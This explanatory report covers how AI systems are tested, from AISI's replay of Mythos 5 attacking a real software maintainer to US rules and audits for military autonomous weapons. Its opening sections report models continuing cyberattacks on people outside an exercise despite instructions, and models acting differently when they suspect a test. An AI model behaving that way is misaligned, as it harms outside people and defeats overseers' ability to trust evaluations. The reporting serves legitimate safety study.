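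In October, AISI published the results of replaying the incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes them in full. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to include up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 included, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If its true rate of continuing were below 88 per cent, the chance of that result would be less than 5 per cent. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

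The researchers also asked the model directly about the situation. After about four of the edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked under conditions where they gave such answers. In some models, the gap between answers and actions was smaller or absent when the question was whether the maintainer was real. Questions alone would have given a misleading picture of what these models do during a long task.

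Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity exercises, several times each, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
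| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 before release and rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In these exercises, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, a large difference that the earlier tests had missed.

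Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 trials, which gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate. But the trials were 100 exercises run three times each, so the bound may be nearer 3 per cent. A more serious problem is that the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how far the newer models have improved and how far they have become better at recognising a test.

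Suppose a model suspected a test in 240 of 300 clean runs. Only the other 60 would be good evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1 to 5 per cent. Even that assumes the model's written reasoning reveals every suspicion, which it may not.

GPT-5.5's clean record has a different weakness as evidence. When the model held back from attacking, the main reason in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, not that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Even if it did not detect that it was being tested, it might still attack in a setting with fewer obstacles.

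A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in use. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because models also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 dismissed a real person as simulated on the basis of unsound arguments, and OpenAI found that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal use. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects a test, because the model may be behaving well as a result of that suspicion.

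AISI's findings come from cybersecurity exercises and may not carry over to other work. Anthropic, which reported similar incidents in its own tests, said such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are active. That is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from ordinary use or from tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

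### Old results and new versions

The network that sorts apples has a single job, its weights stay the same, and every case has a right answer that a person can check. Its test result remains valid as long as the fruit, camera and lighting resemble those in the test. A general-purpose model does many jobs, and its developer may replace it every few months.

Models with similar names or version numbers don't necessarily behave alike. In AISI's exercises, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent across three OpenAI models, and fell from 60 to 0.3 per cent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anyone relying on the previous version's result would have greatly underestimated the rate for the later OpenAI models and greatly overestimated it for Mythos 5.1.

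An old test result still applies to a new version in a few situations:

- The developer changed only something that can't affect the behaviour in question, such as the colours of the screen.
- A separate component that hasn't changed enforces the behaviour, such as a filter that blocks a forbidden command.
- A comparison shows that the two versions almost always give the same output on the inputs that matter.

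The system's instructions, tools and setting also have to stay the same, because changing them can change what a model does even if its weights stay the same.

The comparison relies on a simple inequality. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old apple sorter's failure rate has a bound of 1 in 1,000, and the new sorter agrees with it on all of 30,000 more apples. The two probably disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000 apples, so the new sorter's failure rate is probably below 1.1 in 1,000. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90 per cent. A computer can compare the two outputs, so a person needs to examine only any apples on which they differ.

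This works much less well for an assistant that writes text, because two good answers may share almost no words. Testers then have to judge the new version's answers directly. They can repeat the old tests, but the model may have seen the questions during training, or its developers may have corrected the specific failures those questions exposed. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions, which makes it harder to train a model on the rest. When none of the conditions for carrying over an old result holds, testers can still use it to decide where to look for failures first, but they need new trials to bound the failure rate.

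## How military AI can be checked before use

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He gave his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Parnas had helped develop the practice of dividing programs into parts with narrow interfaces, and had worked on software for military aircraft. He argued that nobody would have good reason to trust the shield's software before its first real use, though he didn't claim that it could never work.

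The missile defense software would have to tell warheads from decoys that an enemy had designed in secret. A realistic test would need a mass missile attack, with nuclear explosions disrupting the sensors. The battle would be over within about half an hour, too soon for programmers to find and repair a fault. Parnas thought that large programs become reliable mainly through use, as people run into faults and get them corrected, and that this software would never have that period of use.

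The panel members who stayed replied that the software was feasible if designers split the shield into loosely coordinated groups of sensors and weapons. They said engineers could test each group separately, and a fault in one would not spread to the rest. Other supporters pointed to the American telephone network, which worked despite its huge size, and argued that even an imperfect shield could deter an attack.

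Splitting the shield into groups handles the problem of its size well, but it does little to prepare the shield for an unknown enemy, because the same new decoy might fool every group at once. The telephone network had become reliable through daily use, which Parnas said the shield would lack.

Parnas's point about the enemy is stronger for trained systems, because a network learns from examples and nobody has examples of equipment the enemy has kept hidden. His point about testing applies to some weapons more than others. An army can fly a small drone against real vehicles hundreds of times, but it can't rehearse the first day of a war between thousands of drones on each side. His point about repair is weaker for most weapons today. A single attack still takes seconds, which is too short for repairs, but wars last for months. Engineers can retrain a network between missions, although this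 doesn't help the people the faulty version has already hit.

### Writing the requirement

Suppose an army wants a drone that flies over a chosen area, looks for lorry-mounted missile launchers, and attacks any it finds without an operator's approval. A trained network classifies each vehicle in the camera image as a launcher or not. The army first has to state how often the drone is allowed to be wrong.

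Imagine an area with 4 launchers and 2,000 other vehicles. The network recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes only one other vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. On average the drones will attack 3.8 launchers and 2 other vehicles, so about a third of the attacks hit the wrong target. If the army wants at most one attack in 100 to be wrong, the false-alarm rate x has to satisfy

2,000x / (3.8 + 2,000x) ≤ 0.01

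which gives about one vehicle in 52,000. By the arithmetic of clean records, testers would need some 156,000 independent vehicles without a false alarm to support that figure. If the area contains no launchers at all, every attack is a mistake, however good the network is. The requirement therefore has to cover where commanders may send the drone as well as what the network does.

Writing a specification shows whether the commanders, engineers and lawyers agree on what the weapon is for. But a specification can't include everything they want. For example, a launcher may stand next to a clinic, and whether attacking it would cause too much civilian harm depends on facts that the camera can't detect.

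### Data, components and simulation

Reviewers next look at the images that the network will learn from. A collection of 40,000 images from 12 flights over one training ground may show only nine launchers, all on dry grass. If the images are divided at random between training and testing, nearly identical frames from the same flight will end up in both, and the test will partly measure how well the network has memorized its training images. Reviewers can prevent this by reserving whole flights for testing. They can also list missing seasons, landscapes and vehicle types, but not those that nobody on their side has seen.

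Engineers then test each component. They score the network on the flights it hasn't seen. The conventional software can meet a higher standard, because a rule such as "never release the weapon outside this boundary or after this time" is exact, and engineers can prove that a small program enforces it whatever the network does. The proof holds only if the drone's position data is correct. If an enemy broadcasts false navigation signals that shift the drone's apparent position by three kilometres, the program will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

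AI now writes some of this conventional software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any change AI makes to a safety-critical function.

Components that work when tested separately can fail when combined. An image-recognition network might label a launcher correctly while the tracking software, working from an image half a second old, attaches the label to the lorry beside it. Simulation can expose faults like this, and it lets engineers try thousands of combinations of height, light and dust. To find out how far to trust the simulator, they can recreate a real flight in it. If the network finds 96 per cent of launchers in the simulated flight and 81 per cent in the real film, the simulator makes the task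 too easy. The comparison can't show how large the gap would be over a city if all the real film comes from grassland.

### Trials against people who want the drone to fail

On a test range, the drone has to deal with real dust, vibration and radio interference, and with an opponent. On the first day it might attack 19 launchers out of 20 and no other vehicles. That night, the crews playing the enemy hang nets over the launchers and bolt lengths of pipe onto old lorries to make them look like launchers. On the second day the drone finds 11 launchers and attacks six of the lorries. The second day gives the army a much better idea of how the drone would do in a war, and gives the engineers examples of nets and pipes to train the drone on.

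The opposing crews in such a trial usually try to save their launchers, but a real enemy might prefer to make the drone hit a bus. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could deliberately trigger such incidents, because a country that suffered one might restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace. Trials should therefore reward the opposing crews for causing attacks on the wrong targets as well as for preventing attacks on the right ones. Even then, the trials cover only the tricks those crews think of in the time they have, while an enemy who captures a drone can experiment on it for months.

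Operator trials test the people along with the machine. Suppose a drone shows its target and waits eight seconds so that a supervisor can cancel the attack, and the supervisor needs five seconds to examine an image. One person can manage one drone, but if two report targets at once, only three seconds remain for the second image, and that attack may go ahead before the supervisor has finished examining it. Testers also need to insert false targets, because a supervisor who sees only correct ones may approve everything and still get a perfect score. These trials show whether trained people can step in when they are rested and safe, but give less evidence about how they will act after 20 hours awake under fire.

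### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Prohibited weapons include those that forces can't direct at a specific military target. The lawyers reviewing the imagined drone need to know how often and where it confuses launchers with other vehicles. They can get this information only from the tests, so if the tests leave out some conditions, the lawyers can't properly assess the drone's use in them.

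The lawyers might approve the drone for open country and forbid its use in towns, where nobody has tested it. Their review can't settle whether a particular attack is lawful, because the commander still has to weigh the expected civilian harm each time. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method, and states don't have to publish their findings or let anyone check them.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews. For weapons that shoot down drones, the Pentagon now wants these reviews finished generally within 10 days after the necessary information arrives. It also tells officials to reuse earlier approvals and test data in comparable cases and to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Reusing test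 data saves time with little downside when the new case is comparable, but for a trained network, a change of season may be enough to make the case different.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate".

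Its section on verification and testing applies to autonomous weapons and also to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon must:

- verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the whole system during development and in realistic operation, including for unexpected behaviour;
- repeatedly test resistance to cyberattack;
- show that any AI is robust "according to design requirements";
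- confirm that people can rapidly reprogram the system using new data;
- collect data after the first operational tests, and test later changes to make sure that critical safety features still work;
- watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing.

The tests must include adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures, as they did on the second day of the range trial. The directive also requires that relevant personnel can explain the technology and that trained operators can readily understand the controls. An operator can understand a button marked "cancel" even if no one can explain the network's weights, so understandable controls are weak evidence that the technology can be explained.

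The directive sets no numerical pass mark. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" and officials to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Leaving out a number is partly defensible, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea needs a different limit from one that targets vehicles near villages. But each programme should set its own limit before testing, since it could otherwise choose one after seeing the results.

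In the same year, a committee of the US National Academies examined how the Air Force tests AI. It found no standard, repeatable method and recommended putting one senior person in charge. Congress's defence act for 2026 calls for a standard framework to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, requested a common evaluation system. A shared system would make it easier to compare rival products, but testers would still have to provide the launchers, landscapes and opponents that a particular weapon has to be tested against.

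### Who approves, and which weapons are exempt

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check that plans, tests, training, legal reviews and monitoring are in place. They can refuse a weapon if the evidence for it is incomplete, but their approval adds no evidence about the weapon itself.

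| Weapon | Needs the senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Supervised, defends bases or crewed platforms by intercepting sudden or massed attacks; aims only at equipment | No |
| Supervised, defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels; aims only at equipment | No |
| Uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including the imagined drone | Yes, twice |

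The exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary procurement checks and the directive's tests. The same hardware can be exempt or not, depending on how its targets are chosen. A drone is semi-autonomous, and so exempt, if it can attack only a particular group of three launchers that an operator chose, but it is autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any launcher of a certain model, because the directive doesn't count a type of vehicle as a specific target group. The two versions might differ by one software setting, and their networks could make the same mistakes.

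Software that recommends targets to people may fall outside the rules for autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would close a gap in the rules, because an operator with a few seconds to accept a recommendation depends on the software almost as much as a drone does.

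The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a significant loophole. It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson's reported 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. After the 2023 update, officials still would not discuss which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since legislated on notification of waivers, in a provision that AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

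### Retesting after a change

The directive describes changes to a weapon partly in terms of its operating states and a table of the possible moves between them. The imagined drone might have five states: travelling, searching, tracking, attacking and returning. It can go from searching to tracking and from tracking to attacking, but not straight from travelling to attacking. If engineers add a state, it needs its own tests, and if they change the table, they may have to repeat the operational tests for the whole system.

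This works well for conventional software but misses much of what matters in a trained network. If engineers retrain the drone's network on pictures of launchers under nets, the five states and the table stay the same, but the network may start tracking hay wagons under tarpaulins. The directive requires appropriate tests after any change, but how much to repeat is a matter of judgement. So is whether the weapon needs a new senior review, which depends on whether its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones.

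Retesting also conflicts with the need to reprogram quickly. If the enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks and a full retest takes six, the fully tested version is always out of date. Engineers can rerun the old test images overnight to check whether the network has got worse at its earlier tasks, but they need new flights to find out whether it works against the new camouflage. Until those flights are finished, a commander must use the older network with its known weaknesses, use the newer one with less evidence, or restrict where the drone may fly.

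### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year. The 3 September deadline has passed, but no revised directive appears to be public, so outsiders can examine only the 2023 text and can't tell whether its tests, approvals or exemptions have changed.

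Memorandum 11 tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Officials had until 3 October to submit standard methods for this, which may stay classified. Agencies must also make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with retesting, because a supplier could otherwise update a model without the army knowing that its test results no longer applied.

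US targeting doctrine, revised in April, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In October, two officials leading Project Agincourt, a new programme for autonomous weapons, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test, and it provides the kind of learning from use that Parnas thought reliable software needs. It therefore makes sense as a way to improve a weapon, but it can't justify the weapon's first use.

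Gallego's letter put six questions to Hegseth and asked for answers by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on an AI system's recommendations?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents to undermine American access to allies' territory?
3. How does it balance rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation?
4. What protects civilians in host countries?
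5. Do allies get briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and how often?
6. Who works on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have its own staff for this?

A defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text doesn't require a human in the loop in the usual sense of the phrase, since it sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

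### Proposals in Congress

Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, would turn much of the directive into law. It would cover many AI systems that are not weapons. A verification would be valid for three years and extend to substantially similar variants. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

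In some respects the bill is looser than the directive. A single official, the under secretary for research and engineering, would verify systems before development and again before fielding, and would consult the vice chairman only before fielding. The under secretary's department also promotes the new technology. Read literally, the bill's exceptions for defensive weapons exempt them from its testing rules too, whereas the directive exempts them only from the senior review. The bill also defines two "levels of human judgment" by how much danger a failure would pose, but doesn't specify what a person must do at either level.

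The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar provisions into its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's text is more specific about human control. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. For a trained network, engineers can save the input image, the output and the exact weights, but they cannot save the logic in a form that investigators can read. The text would also set up a central record of failures and near misses. Under the House version, the Pentagon would mostly have to consider these issues when it updates the directive.

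Neither version is law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate failed to open debate on its bill on 14 July and had not taken it up again by 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text in late November. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee in the new Congress and could start again from a stronger position.

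### Britain and NATO

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre carry out the reviews it requires at several stages of buying a weapon, which gives them a chance to object before the design is final. The government has described this process but doesn't publish the individual reviews. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase about human judgement, this wording leaves the amount of involvement to be decided case by case. In 2024 the ministry added a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which covers military AI generally, not only weapons.

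In 2021, NATO members agreed on principles for military AI that include reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. The alliance's revised 2024 strategy aims for a network of testing facilities across its members. If countries shared results, they wouldn't each have to repeat every trial, but a drone that passed in Spain would still need tests in Norwegian snow. Soldiers also need procedures, which the shared principles don't yet provide. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, compares the policies of Australia's partners and offers draft procedures for units to adapt, because formal doctrine doesn't yet include them.

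### Checking another state's weapons

All these steps work only if the people checking a weapon can open it, test it and question its makers. An inspector from another country usually can't. Inspectors have still been able to verify arms control treaties when they could identify a banned weapon from the outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and looked similar inside its canister. Warheads emit neutrons, so American inspectors could hold a detector near the closed canister and tell from the neutron pattern which missile was inside, without seeing the warhead's design.

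A model's weights give off no physical signal that inspectors could measure. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can have the same mass, shape and heat signature as one that doesn't, and its owner can switch between the two with a software update after the inspectors leave. Handing over the weights would reveal military secrets and still might not show whether the drone waits for approval, since nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its weights.

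In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that each weapon keep a record of its sensor data and its operator's actions. The state would keep the record secret but disclose a cryptographic hash of it, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. In practice, nobody can alter the file without changing the number. If an attack later looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for the record of that attack and check it against the hash. This would make it hard to invent a human decision afterwards, but it would not expose a state that left some attacks unrecorded or whose operators approved every target without looking.

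Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies a similar idea to the training of very large models. Specialised chips would occasionally save a hash of the model's weights during training, and inspectors would check whether these hashes matched the training that the owner had declared. Large training runs can also be noticed from outside because they need thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. The method is much less useful for the imagined drone, because engineers could train a network to recognise launchers on a few ordinary office computers and store the finished weights on a memory card.

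## What the record of military checking shows

Directive 3000.09 describes the tests an autonomous weapon should go through, but outsiders seldom learn how thoroughly anyone checked a particular system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined part of this question in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The report covers military AI in general, from target recognition to AI agents, and measures projects against the Pentagon's own principles for "responsible AI".

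### Ten projects

GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO assessed the projects against six tenets from a 2021 memo, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo indicates what projects should do but isn't a binding instruction.

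| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do its requirements align with the tenets? | 4 said they do not |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |

In the first row, the four offices that had identified no risks may be more worrying than the others, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked. Any weapon that matters has risks, and an office that has identified some has at least looked for them. Czyz said that some of the ten were at an early stage.

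The answers about requirements are harder to excuse. A supplier builds and tests what the requirements specify, so if they don't include monitoring, the finished system may not save the data that monitoring needs. Still, a team could test its system well without having read the 2021 memo. The survey covered procedures and doesn't show how often any of the ten systems makes mistakes.

GAO warns that the results don't generalise to the rest of the department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. Even if GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The survey also predates the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, so it doesn't measure that strategy's effects.

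Some respondents wanted to check AI systems more thoroughly than they could. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, a Marine Corps respondent said that the responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

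### Three people for the whole department

The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help all these projects, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. It belongs to the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

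A council where the military services discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration might have eased.

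The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October. Filling seven posts would help with advice and training but add little testing, because the services and individual programmes do most of the testing.

### Half the staff of the test office

Under a law that covers major weapons programmes, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the services' plans for realistic trials and reports to Congress on the results. It doesn't operate the weapons itself. It is valuable because it is independent of the people who want to buy them.

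In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, in the memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the cut, 82 of them civilians. The order removed about half the posts and nearly two thirds of the civilian ones. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

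Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that Hegseth put the saving at $300 million a year. That is about $6 million for each post removed, so most of it can't have come from salaries.

The cut doesn't prove that any weapon received a worse test, because the office could do the same essential work with half the people if the other half really was redundant. But its AI-related workload is growing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, lists AI and autonomy among the technologies that testers must keep up with, and calls for deep expertise to do so. It also says that live trials of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible", which makes simulation necessary, and that people must keep checking the simulations against physical tests. The office now has fewer reviewers to judge whether those checks are good enough.

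### Thirty days from release to use

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy requires the Pentagon to deploy the newest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their public release. It also defines responsible AI as using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GAO treats this as a clarification of the term, but it shifts the emphasis considerably from an earlier memo about verification and monitoring.

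In 30 days, three people could check a new model's answers to about 3,000 varied tasks, assuming each answer takes ten minutes to judge and the work takes 500 hours in total. If they found no serious mistakes, they could be fairly confident that the model makes fewer than one per 1,000 similar tasks. To be equally confident that it makes fewer than one per 100,000, testers would need to check 300,000 tasks, which would take about 300 people in the same time. Automated judging would save most of this labour but would miss some failures.

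A month is also little time to investigate anything strange. About three months after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, the UK AI Security Institute published its study of why the model did so. Since behaviour can change sharply from one version to the next, testers can't make up for the short time by relying on the previous model's results.

A 30-day limit is reasonable for a model that summarises procurement documents, because a person can catch its errors and a missed error does little harm. The limit is much harder to defend for a model that helps choose targets. The Pentagon could meet the deadline for office models and hold back targeting models until they have been tested separately. Much of the danger in the rule depends on whether it does this.

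### The case for speed

Hegseth said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A serious argument supports this view. Suppose enemy drones attack a base ten times a month. The existing guns stop four attacks, and a new, imperfect AI-guided gun would stop seven. During six more months of testing, 18 attacks would get through that the new gun could have stopped. Both sides of the debate over testing should count those attacks as well as the risk that the gun might hit an airliner.

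American weapons do arrive slowly. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019. By the time a weapon is ready, the military may be facing a different enemy from the one it planned for.

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), tests expose faults that already exist in weapon programmes and aren't usually the cause of delays. Programmes begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the tests will go. GAO recommends involving testers while a programme is still choosing its approach, and testing repeatedly as the design develops. The rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most of the spending largely did not require this.

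A programme that follows this advice gets faster because engineers find faults while they are cheap to fix. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its testing facilities and to reduce oversight of tests. GAO's findings support modernising the facilities much more than reducing oversight.

### Letting combat decide

Under Project Agincourt's plan, competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which weapons win large orders. This goes further because weapons would be selected partly by how they perform in use. The test office has a related plan to collect data from the early operational use of basic versions of a weapon.

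Combat exposes a system to conditions that no test range can provide, such as an enemy who is really trying to win and the weather at the front. It is a good way to find frequent faults. If one drone reaches its target in 95 flights out of 100 and another in 60, commanders will know which to buy more of.

Testing is less likely to catch rare faults. A drone that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 test flights without doing so. If the Pentagon then orders 50,000 and flies each one once, it should expect about 50 attacks on the wrong target.

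Combat also makes it hard to check whether a drone identified its target correctly. On a test range, the testers know which lorry carried the launcher. After a real attack, the wreck is often behind enemy lines, and the drone's own camera may provide the only record of what it hit. If the network mistook a water tanker for a launcher, its labels would show a launcher being destroyed. Unless somebody investigates using other evidence, the mistake counts as a success and helps the manufacturer win the next order.

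Combat performance can therefore replace some guesses about the enemy and some comparisons between products, but not trials before first use or the search for rare and unnoticed errors. Exercises can do some of this testing, provided that the scoring penalises attacks on the wrong targets and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal, which nobody did for the Patriot.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot down both aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it did very well against its intended targets but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one, according to a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon.

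The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in what they took to be self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's radio query, was probably not working.

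On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend them to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready.

Testing had uncovered part of the problem. The Defense Science Board wrote that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever made sure it was properly fixed. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had also shown the software misclassifying aircraft, and that neither the software nor the crews' training had adequately accounted for this.

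No test could reproduce the scale of the war. Some 60 Patriot units operated under about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, which gave the units millions of occasions to misidentify one. With 3 million such occasions, a system that wrongly fires once in a million would do so three times on average. Testers would have needed about 3 million encounters without a wrongful firing to show that the rate was that low. There were also more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so a setting that looked sensible for a heavy missile attack was dangerous in the war that took place.

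The crews knew how to operate the system but had little idea when it was likely to be wrong. Their training taught them to recognise generic threats and trust the software, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. An operator with a minute to decide, no independent view of the sky and a habit of trusting the screen can do little to check the system. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which is sensible when most objects overhead are friendly, though it would slow the response to a mass missile attack.

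The Patriot's classifier was conventional software, so an engineer could have read its criteria for an anti-radiation missile and asked whether a jet descending towards its base would meet them. Before the failure, people who could have understood this weakness didn't connect it with the place where they were sending the weapon. Engineers usually have no written criteria to read in a trained network, so the same mistake would be harder to find before a war.

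### Maven's accuracy

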